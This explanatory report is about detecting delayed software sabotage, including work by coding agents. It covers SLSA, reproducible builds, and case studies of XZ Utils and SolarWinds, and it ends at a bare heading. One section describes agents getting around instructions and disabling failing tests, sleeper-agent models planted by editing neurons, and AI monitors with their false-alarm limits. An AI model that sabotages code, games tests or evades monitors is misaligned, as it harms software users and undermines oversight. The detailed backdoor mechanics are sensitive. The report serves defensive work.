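# Catching Slow-Acting Sabotage in Agentic Software Engineering

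## How a code change reaches users, and why harm can come late

Software sabotage is a deliberate change that harms the software's owner or users while appearing to be ordinary work. Someone can weaken a test, plant a flaw or tamper with an outside component, and the program may keep working for weeks or months before the damage comes. The best-known recent case is the backdoor that a trusted contributor placed in XZ Utils, a compression tool found across Linux systems. An engineer came across it in 2024. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit code changes with little human direction, now have the same opportunity.

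### From edit to installation

In an invented example, a company sells an invoicing program that customers run on their own servers, and an engineer asks an agent to make the invoice search faster. The agent works in a repository, the shared store of the program's source code and its history. It starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. There it edits four files, runs the tests and saves the result as a commit, a recorded set of edits.

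The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before merging. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers see a description, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files (the "diff"), on which they can comment. If they object, the agent adds more commits. Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every proposed change. Some projects also scan for known patterns of insecure code or use fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to expose faults. Once the required reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the change into the main branch, making it part of the software.

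Customers still do not have the change. A build system first has to turn the source code into files that a computer can run, and it also pulls in the program's dependencies, the outside code the program relies on. The company then publishes the finished files as a release. Open-source projects usually do this through a package registry, such as PyPI for Python. Customers install the release when they choose to, or an automatic update installs it for them.

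Tampering can happen at any link in this chain, and pull request reviewers see only the first part of it. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting the chain, goes through it link by link and cites known cases. A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used repository access to push a commit that redirected money to the contractor. Attackers broke into the PHP language's own code server and inserted two malicious commits. At Codecov, which makes testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the product, and reviewing Codecov's source code would not have revealed it.

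A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or tools they trust, often through dependencies. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI stole cloud and GitHub credentials as soon as Python started. Google's threat researchers think that AI assistants have made attacks through dependencies easier by speeding up development, which has probably led developers to give outside packages less scrutiny, according to Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Coker gives no measurement to support this view.

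### How much of this code agents write

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that month. The 40% figure covers only first drafts, so it doesn't show how much people rewrote before merging, and it doesn't measure quality. Agents do more in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found them everywhere in its sample, and they had built many of the projects almost entirely, though the study missed some agent activity. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported Google's figure for April, which covers code subject to engineers' approval. Nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the whole industry.

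*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that took up AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. This could reflect worse code or more careful reviewing. Either way, the load on reviewers rose, but the data do not establish how often a reviewer under that load misses a harmful change.

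### Why the harm comes late

A backdoor is hidden code that gives access or privileges to whoever knows the secret trigger. A latent vulnerability is a security flaw that lies unused in the code until someone exploits it. Most latent vulnerabilities are honest mistakes, but the same missing line could also be sabotage, and an investigator needs to know how the flaw got there to tell which it is.

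A backdoor or a planted vulnerability can sit in a program for a long time without any symptom, because it does no harm until somebody uses the trigger or finds the flaw. Other harmful code is set to run on a certain date. A weakened test takes even longer to cause harm, because it does no damage until a later, innocent change breaks what the test used to check and CI passes that change.

Two spans of time matter, and they are easy to run together. Delay to harm is the time from a change entering the software to its first harmful effect. Time to detection is the time from the same starting point to someone recognising the change as harmful. Suppose that the agent's faster invoice search also drops a check on who is asking for the invoice:

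| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A reviewer approves the pull request and merges it |
| 14 | The company releases the new version |
| 95 | An outsider uses the gap to copy one customer's invoices |
| 130 | The customer complains of a leak, and engineers suspect a stolen password |
| 160 | An engineer traces the leak to the missing check |

The delay to harm is 95 days and the time to detection is 160 days. The complaint on day 130 does not count as detection because nobody had yet connected it to the change. If a routine search of the code had found the missing check on day 60, the time to detection would have been 60 days and no invoices would have leaked.

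A long delay therefore gives defenders time, but by day 95 more customers have installed the release, other code depends on the change, and the reviewer has forgotten it. All published figures for time to detection come only from cases that somebody found, so the true average, including undiscovered cases, must be longer.

### How an agent could come to make a harmful change

Agents have already acted on the live internet during a UK government test, so what might lead one to do harm is a practical question. There are three main possibilities.

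An outsider may have manipulated the agent, either through text that it reads while working or through its training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The same research found that advanced AI agents can pick out the anomalous edits, but this requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which a company renting a model over the internet doesn't have.

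An agent may also pursue a goal of its own, though the evidence for this is thin. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions for five months, and that no real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Developers still take the possibility seriously. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Those incidents justify more caution about what the models may do, but they do not establish that any model had its own goals.

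An agent may also take a reckless route to completing its task. OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and published an account of the problems. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets these problems as models getting around their instructions and restrictions to complete a task, even when the user obviously would not want that. Such an agent might disable a failing test to finish the job. Strictly speaking, this is not sabotage, because the agent does not intend harm. But disabling the test does the same damage whatever the motive, and a reviewer can't easily tell the motive from the diff.

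### Where people can catch it

Someone can catch sabotage at four points: before merge, at release, in operation, and in a later search of code or records.

Stopping a harmful change takes the least effort before merge, when the change is small, a reviewer is looking at it, and nobody depends on it yet. According to SLSA, review by a second person could have caught the contractor's commit in the SushiSwap case. Automated tests help less than a passing result implies, because each test covers only the behaviour its author thought of. A pass is even weaker evidence when the pull request changes the tests along with the code.

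At release, the main tool is provenance, a verifiable record of the source code and build process that produced a piece of software. A registry or a customer's installer can refuse a package whose provenance does not lead back to the project's own repository. A reproducible build goes further by giving bit-for-bit the same output from the same source, so outsiders can rebuild the program and compare. Either method would expose a file like the one at Codecov.

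Neither would help with the invoicing program. SLSA separates build integrity (the release comes from the right, unmodified source) from source integrity (the source is what its producer intended, went through the expected process, and stayed unmodified after acceptance). The code with the missing permission check went through the expected process. A reviewer approved it, the build system compiled it correctly, and its provenance is valid. SLSA explicitly leaves code quality outside its scope. This limit matters a good deal for coding agents because they do most of their work on the source side.

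Once the program is in operation, people can check its logs and watch for strange network connections, crashes, slowdowns and complaints. This can expose a change that every reader of the code missed, but often the first odd behaviour is the harm itself, as on day 95 above. People can catch the flaw in time this way only if some side effect appears before anyone uses it.

A later search can begin at any time after the merge. Engineers may re-examine old code with scanners, fuzzing or an AI model, or search records, mainly the project's history and the agent's transcripts. A transcript stores an agent's reasoning, commands and results, and investigators seldom have anything like it for a human programmer. Searchers also know things the original reviewer could not have known. For example, once they have confirmed one bad change, they have reason to check everything else the same agent submitted.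 All this depends on someone having kept the records. If the invoicing company deletes transcripts after 30 days, the one for the search feature is gone two months before the first invoice leaks.

### What an alarm is worth

Any check that raises alarms, whether a scanner, an AI monitor or a suspicious reviewer, has two error figures. The detection rate is the share of harmful changes that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags. Neither one gives the chance that a particular alarm is real. For that one also needs the base rate, the share of all changes that are in fact sabotage:

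share of alarms that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The numerator is the share of all changes that raise real alarms, and the denominator is the share that raise any alarm, real or false. This is Bayes' theorem, and it shows that when sabotage is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one change in 100,000 is sabotage, and that a check flags 90% of sabotage and 1% of harmless changes. Out of ten million changes, 100 are sabotage, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless changes, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to review them all and find those 90.

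Raising the detection rate to 100% barely helps, because the number of real alarms only rises from 90 to 100 out of 100,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 1,000 false alarms beside the 90 real ones, so one alarm in twelve is real. Running a second check on everything the first one flagged has a similar effect. If the second check had the same detection and false alarm rates as the first, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and the two checks together would miss 19 of the original 100. That arithmetic holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, and two monitors that run on the same AI model may well not.

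The volume of code changes makes the problem worse. EconoTimes reports that GitHub averaged 3.5 million merged pull requests a day in the year to September. A 1% false alarm rate across all of them would mean about 35,000 false alarms a day.

OpenAI's monitor produced far fewer alerts. IT Brief UK reported that it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in those five months, many of them from staff who had provoked bad behaviour on purpose to test the system. People can read that many, but the list could be short either because there was little to find or because the monitor missed a lot. As evidence that it works, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this only tests it against problems people had already noticed. To measure a detection rate properly, researchers need changes that they know to be harmful, and a few have run the calculation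 above with rates measured that way. The base rate is harder to measure because nobody can count undiscovered sabotage, so it makes sense to try the formula with several guesses before trusting any one answer.

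## The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils includes a compression library, liblzma, that other software uses. For most of the project's history its only maintainer was a volunteer, Lasse Collin, who decided which changes to accept and published the releases. In February 2024 a second maintainer, using the name "Jia Tan", published a release with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed it about five weeks later, after investigating why his logins had become slow.

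### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the events from public emails and commits in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan's first patch added a harmless settings file for text editors, and the patches that soon followed also look fine in retrospect. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" began complaining about slow progress on the project's mailing list. "Dennis Ens" later did the same, and by June they were calling for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks the two complainers were probably invented to pressure Collin.

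| Date | Event | Days since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first patch | 0 |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly into the repository | 427 |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan merges the files that hold the backdoor | 847 |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the tampered version 5.6.0 | 848 |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor | 862 |
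| 28 March 2024 | Freund privately warns Debian, a Linux distribution | 881 |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund discloses the backdoor publicly | 882 |

The preparation took 848 days, almost two years and four months, and for about half of that time Jia Tan could already merge changes alone. The first tampered release was out for 34 days before the public warning. Time to detection was also 34 days, counted from the merge on 23 February to Freund's private warning. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates the first backdoor commit to 22 January, which would make the time to detection 66 days. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor, so there is no delay to harm to report.

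Przymus and Durieux reviewed the project's history and found only eight malicious commits. Most of Jia Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which earned trust without attracting much scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used machine translation, because the translations covered so many languages, and they expect language models to make it easier to build credibility this way.

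The clean-up took longer. Collin had to recheck almost three years of contributions, and he published clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after the disclosure.

### Where the harmful parts lay

Most of the backdoor was compiled machine code inside two binary files, which Jia Tan added to the repository as test inputs. A compression library needs binary test files, including deliberately damaged ones, to test how it handles bad data. Reviewers can't read these files as they would source code.

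An altered build script extracted the code from those files and built it into liblzma. The script was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that a maintainer packs and signs for each version. Debian and many other distributions built XZ from that archive instead of from the repository. Archives often contain files that the repository lacks, because maintainers generate long set-up scripts at release time so that users don't have to.

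Someone who read the whole repository would have found two opaque data files and nothing that used them. Collin writes in Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, the project's own statement, that the files are harmless without the trigger code, which never entered the repository. He decided to leave them in its history. The archive contained both the data files and the trigger script, but the script was surrounded by tens of thousands of lines of generated code.

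The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts services on Linux. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, which brought the backdoor into OpenSSH, where it took over a function that OpenSSH calls when checking keys. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) points out that the backdoor became active only inside OpenSSH. Ordinary tests or fuzzing of XZ alone therefore had little chance of triggering it.

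When Freund found the tampered versions, they had reached mostly test and development systems. TechTarget's *XZ backdoor discovery reveals Linux supply chain attack* lists Fedora's development version, Debian's testing and unstable branches, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which carried the backdoor from 7 to 28 March. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Ubuntu and Amazon Linux were unaffected.

### How Freund found it

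Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes a few odd symptoms on Debian machines over several weeks. SSH logins used a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, reported errors in liblzma. He found that a failed login under a nonexistent user name took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one.

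Freund then recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, looked for where the two runs diverged, and went through that code with a debugger. The slow step was a search through tables of function names in memory, which a compression library has no reason to do during a login. He first assumed that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy. When he found the same code in XZ's own release archives, he chose not to report it to the project because its maintainer appeared to be involved. He says he is not a security researcher or a reverse engineer.

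There was a warning before the lucky discovery of the half-second delay. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the Valgrind errors began to appear in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, nine days after the release, and pointed to the function where the backdoor started. The automatic check had worked, but the saboteur handled the alarm. Jia Tan gave a false explanation and then changed the test files so that the errors stopped. If an independent developer had traced the errors to their cause, the time to detection could have been closer to ten days. That would have taken a skilled person a few days, for what looked like a minor bug with a fix already on the way.

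### Comparing the release archive with the repository

Since the altered script was only in the archive, developers soon proposed comparing every archive with its repository. This would have shown the script, but it is unclear whether anyone would have noticed it.

In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Otto Kekalainen made the comparison for version 5.8.1, a clean later release. The archive added a set-up script of 26,434 lines, a change log of 17,392 lines and dozens of other files, including a legitimate file with the same name as the script that Jia Tan had altered. Kekalainen concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have caught the backdoor this way, because new files of that kind are normal and their code always looks cryptic. The altered script had a suspiciously high version number and differed from the copies in other Debian packages, but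 Kekalainen considers checking for such things far too much work. That is fair for a person reading files, but a program could probably compare generated files with their published originals across a whole distribution. Somebody would still have to look at each legitimate local change.

*Verified Reproducible Tarballs* proposes that projects produce archives anyone can regenerate and verify, which would remove most of this noise. PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, already generates its archives reproducibly. But each project has to adopt the practice itself, so it will take years to spread.

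*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a check that a distribution can run without the project's help. The distribution builds the program twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the copy that GitHub generates from the repository, and compares the results. Harmless differences between the two sources, such as extra documentation, don't change the compiled library, so they don't show up in the comparison. When Malka built liblzma both ways from a clean version of XZ, the results were identical.

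The two libraries were identical on the tampered version too. Malka works on NixOS, which the backdoor did not target, so the script had not modified the library there. When he changed a setting to make the build resemble a targeted one, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the other was 210. The check therefore has to run on the systems that people use. If Debian had run it when it took in version 5.6.0 on 26 February, it would probably have detected the difference two days after the release.

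The method requires building each package a second time, and it works only if the build is reproducible. Malka tested 17 NixOS snapshots from 2017 to 2023. XZ built reproducibly in all of them, but in 12, one or two other core packages did not.

Some Debian developers doubted that closing the gap would have helped. In the mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, Jia Tan would have put the script there too. A reply said that more developers build and test from the repository, so more people would have had a chance to notice. Another message in the thread pointed out that the backdoor itself was already in a commit, which gives Bernat's argument some support because nobody had questioned it there. Still, committing the script would have given reviewers a dated, line-by-line record of it, which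 the archive did not.

### Questioning test files that no test uses

Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two binary files. A program can look for unused test files by listing the data files in a test folder and searching the test code for their names. This check could have flagged both files on 23 February, before the release and earlier than any comparison of archives could have.

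Running such a search takes almost no effort. Following up the results takes more, and nobody seems to have measured how many harmless files it would flag. Kekalainen thinks that only another XZ developer could have seen anything wrong with the commit, since programmers often add test data carelessly and explain it later or never. Jia Tan also pushed it straight into the main branch without a pull request, so no reviewer was prompted to ask what the files were for.

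In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) addressed the same weakness through the build system. Compiling a program should not normally involve its test data. Their tool, Foreman, runs each stage of a build, records which files the stage opens, and checks them against a list of what that stage may open. They barred XZ's compile stage from the folder of test inputs and built the tampered version. Foreman gave two warnings, which named the two files that held the backdoor.

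Foreman is only 177 lines of Python, but someone has to write the list of permissions by hand for each project. Pappas and Gazzillo report that also barring the configuration stage from the test files would have caused dozens of false alarms, because that stage opens those files legitimately. They chose their rule knowing how the attack worked, although it is a natural rule that needs no knowledge of this particular backdoor. They have not yet tried the tool on a large set of other projects, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

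### Watching for changes of maintainer

All these checks work only once harmful code exists. Records of who does what in a project could have prompted questions more than a year before then. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 meeting on government software supply chains stressed the importance of knowing who develops a piece of software and how far to trust them.

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, tested whether a database query could help. She collected the contribution records of about twenty open-source projects, XZ among them, and searched for two patterns:

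- **Merging one's own work early.** The query looked for people who had merged their own pull requests without anyone else's review within two years of their first contribution. She then excluded anyone who had started more than four years ago, which left seven names, and anyone whose first such merge did not come after their first commit, which left four. The records covered 1,996 people who had written a pull request. Jia Tan was one of them.
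- **Doing a large share of the work in a short time.** Here the query looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being present for less than 20% of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of XZ's commits in 12.5% of its history. With only the four-year exclusion, this query also returned four names.

The other names belonged to five legitimate contributors. Both queries had flagged one of them, who had taken over a project after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Checking five people takes little work. Jia Tan first met the self-merging condition in December 2022, about 14 months before the tampered release.

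But Nealon drew the patterns from accounts of what Jia Tan had done and set the thresholds with those figures in view, so finding Jia Tan is little evidence of how often the query would catch other saboteurs. Run across thousands of projects, it would flag many more innocent people and perhaps no saboteur. Przymus and Durieux also object that the warning signs are hard to tell from the behaviour of a keen and capable volunteer. Flagging people can harm them too, which is why Nealon advises against presuming malice, and a project short of help can easily drive away its next honest maintainer. Such a query is probably best used to decide where to require a second reviewer, which would only delay an innocent person.

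### Comparing the compiled programs with language models

A distribution or a customer may have only the compiled program. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the backdoor by comparing two compiled versions of liblzma, 5.4.7 and the tampered 5.6.0.

Their system first translates both versions back into rough source code and discards every function that has not changed. For XZ this left 79 functions. A model then describes each one and rates it as none, low, medium or high in five categories, which the system converts into numbers and combines:

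S = 1 − (1 − behaviour) × (1 − resources)

M = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

score = 5.3 × S + 6.1 × M, rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if M is 0)

S measures how sensitive the function's actions are, for example whether it opens network connections or touches system files. M measures the damage the function could do to secrets, data or services. A medium rating counts as 0.35 in the first two categories and 0.39 in the other three. A function with a medium rating for behaviour and integrity, and none for the rest, therefore scores 4.3. If the model rates the possible damage as none, the score is zero however odd the behaviour.

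Both models tested, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, scored the injected functions among the top five of 79. GPT-5 put them at the top, while GPT-5 mini generally gave them lower scores. The system then passed the descriptions of the top five to a model for a verdict on the whole update. GPT-5 judged the update malicious from either model's descriptions. GPT-5 mini judged it malicious from GPT-5's descriptions but benign from its own. In that last case, the shortlist would have been more useful to a human reviewer than the verdict, because it included the injected functions.

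This was one known backdoor, and analyses of it had been online for over a year. GPT-5's descriptions mention liblzma by name, so the model may have recalled the case from training. A larger test by Udeshi and colleagues avoids that problem by planting three kinds of malware in six open-source programs, for a total of 392 comparisons. At its best setting, GPT-5 mini caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

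The 98% figure depends on the mix of updates in the test, three-quarters of which were malicious. The figures imply about four false alarms on 98 clean updates, a false alarm rate of roughly 4%. If one release in a thousand were tampered with, surely an overestimate for ordinary software, only about one alarm in 60 would be real. For a distribution with thousands of packages, the method is therefore a way to choose which updates to review first.

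In newer, harder tests, an AI agent gets a program with no earlier version to compare it with. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted fairly obvious backdoors in network software and gave agents standard tools for analysing compiled code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. In one failure, the model reached the right function and saw that it ran a shell command, but decided this was normal behaviour without checking where the command came from. Across the models, the agents falsely reported a backdoor in 28% of runs on clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues want that figure below 0.001% before anyone relies on such a tool.

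In the later rankings in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. But only some of the benchmark's 33 tasks use clean programs, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be several per cent. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, published in August 2026, still found agents much weaker on compiled programs than on source code. Quesma's rankings include none of the models released in late 2026, which may well do better.

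## The SolarWinds build-system attack

SolarWinds, an American software company, makes Orion, a program that large companies and government agencies use to manage their internal networks. In 2020 intruders put a backdoor into Orion by altering one file on a build server while it was compiling the product. They did not change the source code that SolarWinds developers stored and reviewed. SolarWinds then signed the compiled product and sent it to customers as a normal update. Almost ten months passed before FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network.

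### Fifteen months of access

Most of the dates come from SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021). SUNBURST is the investigators' name for the backdoor. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) gives the exact day of the first known access. In December 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the intruders had been breaking into government and company networks since at least March.

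| Date | Event | Days since backdoored releases began |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | Intruders enter SolarWinds' development environment | −169 |
| October 2019 | An Orion release carries a harmless test change | −142 to −112 |
| 20 February 2020 | Backdoored releases begin | 0 |
| By March 2020 | Intruders are active on customers' machines | At most 40 |
| June 2020 | Intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems | 102 to 131 |
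| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack | 296 |

iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* puts the start of the real attack on 2 February. That is probably a slip. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical report by one of the firms investigating for SolarWinds, found a build time of 20 February in the tool that inserted the backdoor.

The delay to harm was therefore at most about 40 days, and the time to detection was 296 days. The October test change did no damage, but it was already an unauthorised change in a shipped product. Measured from that change, the time to detection was more than 400 days.

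The security firm DomainTools concluded that the same group had probably been active on victims' networks before February 2020. No release contained the backdoor yet, so it can't have caused that activity, and the delay to harm stays the same.

In a joint statement in January 2021, the FBI, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies said the attack had affected about 18,000 customers. They said the intruders had gone further into the networks of a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies. In April the US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

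### Why reviewing the source could not help

CrowdStrike studied a tool that intruders had put on a SolarWinds build server. When the server began to compile Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. The tool's makers also took care not to break the build, since a failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause.

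The altered file existed only on the build server while a build was running, so every check on the stored source examined code without the alteration. Neither a reviewer reading the pull requests nor an auditor reading the whole repository a year later would have found anything wrong. SolarWinds' signature didn't protect customers either. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but SolarWinds signed Orion after the tampering.

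FireEye eventually found the backdoor in the compiled product. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2021 that the first clue was a second phone registered for one employee's login codes. Security staff noticed it and called the employee, who had not registered it. FireEye's investigators then traced the intrusion back to their Orion server and disassembled the program's compiled code.

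SolarWinds later reviewed its support records and found two cases from before FireEye's discovery that it believes may be related. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security firms, but they never determined the cause of the suspicious activity. SolarWinds missed the backdoor again in the second case, in November, shortly before the discovery. FireEye had a stronger reason to keep investigating until it suspected the product itself, because it had a confirmed intruder on its own network.

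### Two builders comparing hashes

Reproducible builds make it possible to check the build itself, which would not have depended on anyone noticing a strange phone. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes them, says the aim is to let several independent parties agree on whether a build was compromised.

The comparison uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash. Suppose that the invoicing company from the first section wants outsiders to check its latest release:

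1. The company publishes the exact commit it built from, along with the versions and settings of its compiler and other build tools.
2. Builder A and Builder B, who share no machines or passwords, each fetch that commit and install those tools.
3. Each runs the build and computes the hash of the finished file.
4. They compare their hashes with each other and with the hash of the file that customers download.

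With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the main outcomes are:

| Builder A | Builder B | Published file | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1f | 7c1f | 7c1f | The published file matches the source |
| 7c1f | 7c1f | e09a | Something altered the file during or after the company's build |
| 7c1f | 52bd | 7c1f | Builder B has different tools or a tampered machine |
| 7c1f | 52bd | e09a | The build is not reproducible, so the comparison settles nothing |

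Orion would have given the second result. Its source is private, so outsiders could not have rebuilt it, but SolarWinds could have run a second build server that the intruders did not control. Comparing the two servers' builds of the October 2019 release would have given the company a chance to find the test change about four months before the first backdoored release. After June 2020, comparing only the newest build could have shown a match while customers were still running tampered versions, so old releases need checking for as long as people use them.

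Most mismatches between builds have innocent causes, such as a date or time zone that the build writes into the file. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that sound files in GNOME Clocks, an alarm-clock program, came out with different serial numbers until a developer switched to another audio encoder. Until developers remove such differences from a program's build, a malicious change can go unnoticed among them.

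Users can rely on others to do the rebuilding. Reproducible Builds (2025) describes repro-threshold, a tool that installs a Debian package only if a chosen number of trusted rebuilders have confirmed it. If a user required two out of three, for example, an attacker would have to compromise the official build and two of the rebuilders in the same way.

### Signed provenance and the SLSA levels

Signed provenance lets customers check how a file was built without anyone building the program a second time. The build platform records the hash of the finished file, the repository and commit it used, and the build process it followed, then signs the record. Before installing the file, a customer's software checks that the signature comes from a trusted platform and that the hash matches the download. It also has to check that the repository and process are the expected ones, because a valid record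 can describe a build from somebody else's repository.

The SLSA specification grades these protections. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November 2025, which added levels for source code. The build levels come from SLSA's *Build* and the source levels from SLSA's *Source*:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Build 0 | None |
| Build 1 | A provenance record exists, though anyone could easily forge it |
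| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps, which protects against tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | The project uses version control |
| Source 2 | The project preserves its full history, with a tamper-resistant record of who changed what and when |
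| Source 3 | The platform that hosts the source enforces the project's own rules, such as required tests |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

Build level 2 would not have been enough for Orion, because the build server could have truthfully recorded the clean commit it started from and then signed that record for a file containing the backdoor. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists SolarWinds as a compromised build process and points to the stronger security that higher levels require. Level 3 would have made the attack harder, but intruders who control the build platform may still be able to make it sign a false record. An independent rebuild does not rely on that platform. Projects can combine signed provenance with independent rebuilds, since SLSA also accepts provenance that a platform signs after reproducing the build. A separate set of levels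 for the build environment is still in development.

SLSA's source level 4 matters most for coding agents. It requires two trusted people to agree to each change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent cannot be one of the two. If an agent submits a pull request under its own account, two people have to review it. If an engineer submits the agent's work as their own, one other reviewer is enough, even if the engineer barely read it. Any edits during the review also need approval.

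SLSA makes an exception for "trusted robots", which an organisation may allow to merge changes without two-party review. Its example is Dependabot, a service that updates dependencies. A robot qualifies only if no single person can change its identity or code. A coding agent could formally meet that condition, but one person's instructions, or a file it reads, can still change what it does. Exempting an agent would remove the review that level 4 is meant to guarantee.

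### Matching the source is not enough

Like the invoicing program in the first section, a product can match its source exactly and still do harm, because the source itself may contain harmful code. This happened with XZ Utils, whose own maintainer added the backdoor files. SLSA's list of threats includes a producer who deliberately ships harmful code.

A compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a program even when the program's source code is clean. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, made this argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually build each new version with an older one. Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source code, it adds to the new compiler both the code that inserts the backdoor and the code that copies the attack into later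 compilers. The saboteur can then delete the malicious code from the source, and each new compiler will still inherit it from the last one.

Someone could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding the backdoor. Comparing hashes from two builders would not reveal it either if both used the bad compiler, because they would produce the same backdoored file.

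David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a reply in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and the second compiler T:

1. Compile S with T. The result, compiler B, should behave as S specifies, although its bytes will differ from A's because T generates machine code in its own way.
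2. Compile S with B to get compiler C.
3. Compile S with A to get compiler D.
4. Compare C and D bit for bit.

If A corresponds to S, then A and B are two versions of the same program and should produce the same output when they compile S, so C and D should be identical. If A adds hidden code when it compiles itself, D will contain that code and C will not. The comparison works only if the compilers give the same output every time and T does not carry the same hidden code. T can be slow or produce inefficient programs, so many compilers can serve as T. But a match proves only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S.

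Choosing T has become easier. In February, Reproducible Builds reported on a master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau, who wrote a C compiler called pnut that can build itself from readable source using any standard Unix shell. Different groups have written these shells independently, so a saboteur would have to tamper with all of them to be sure of corrupting the check.

### How far adoption has come in 2026

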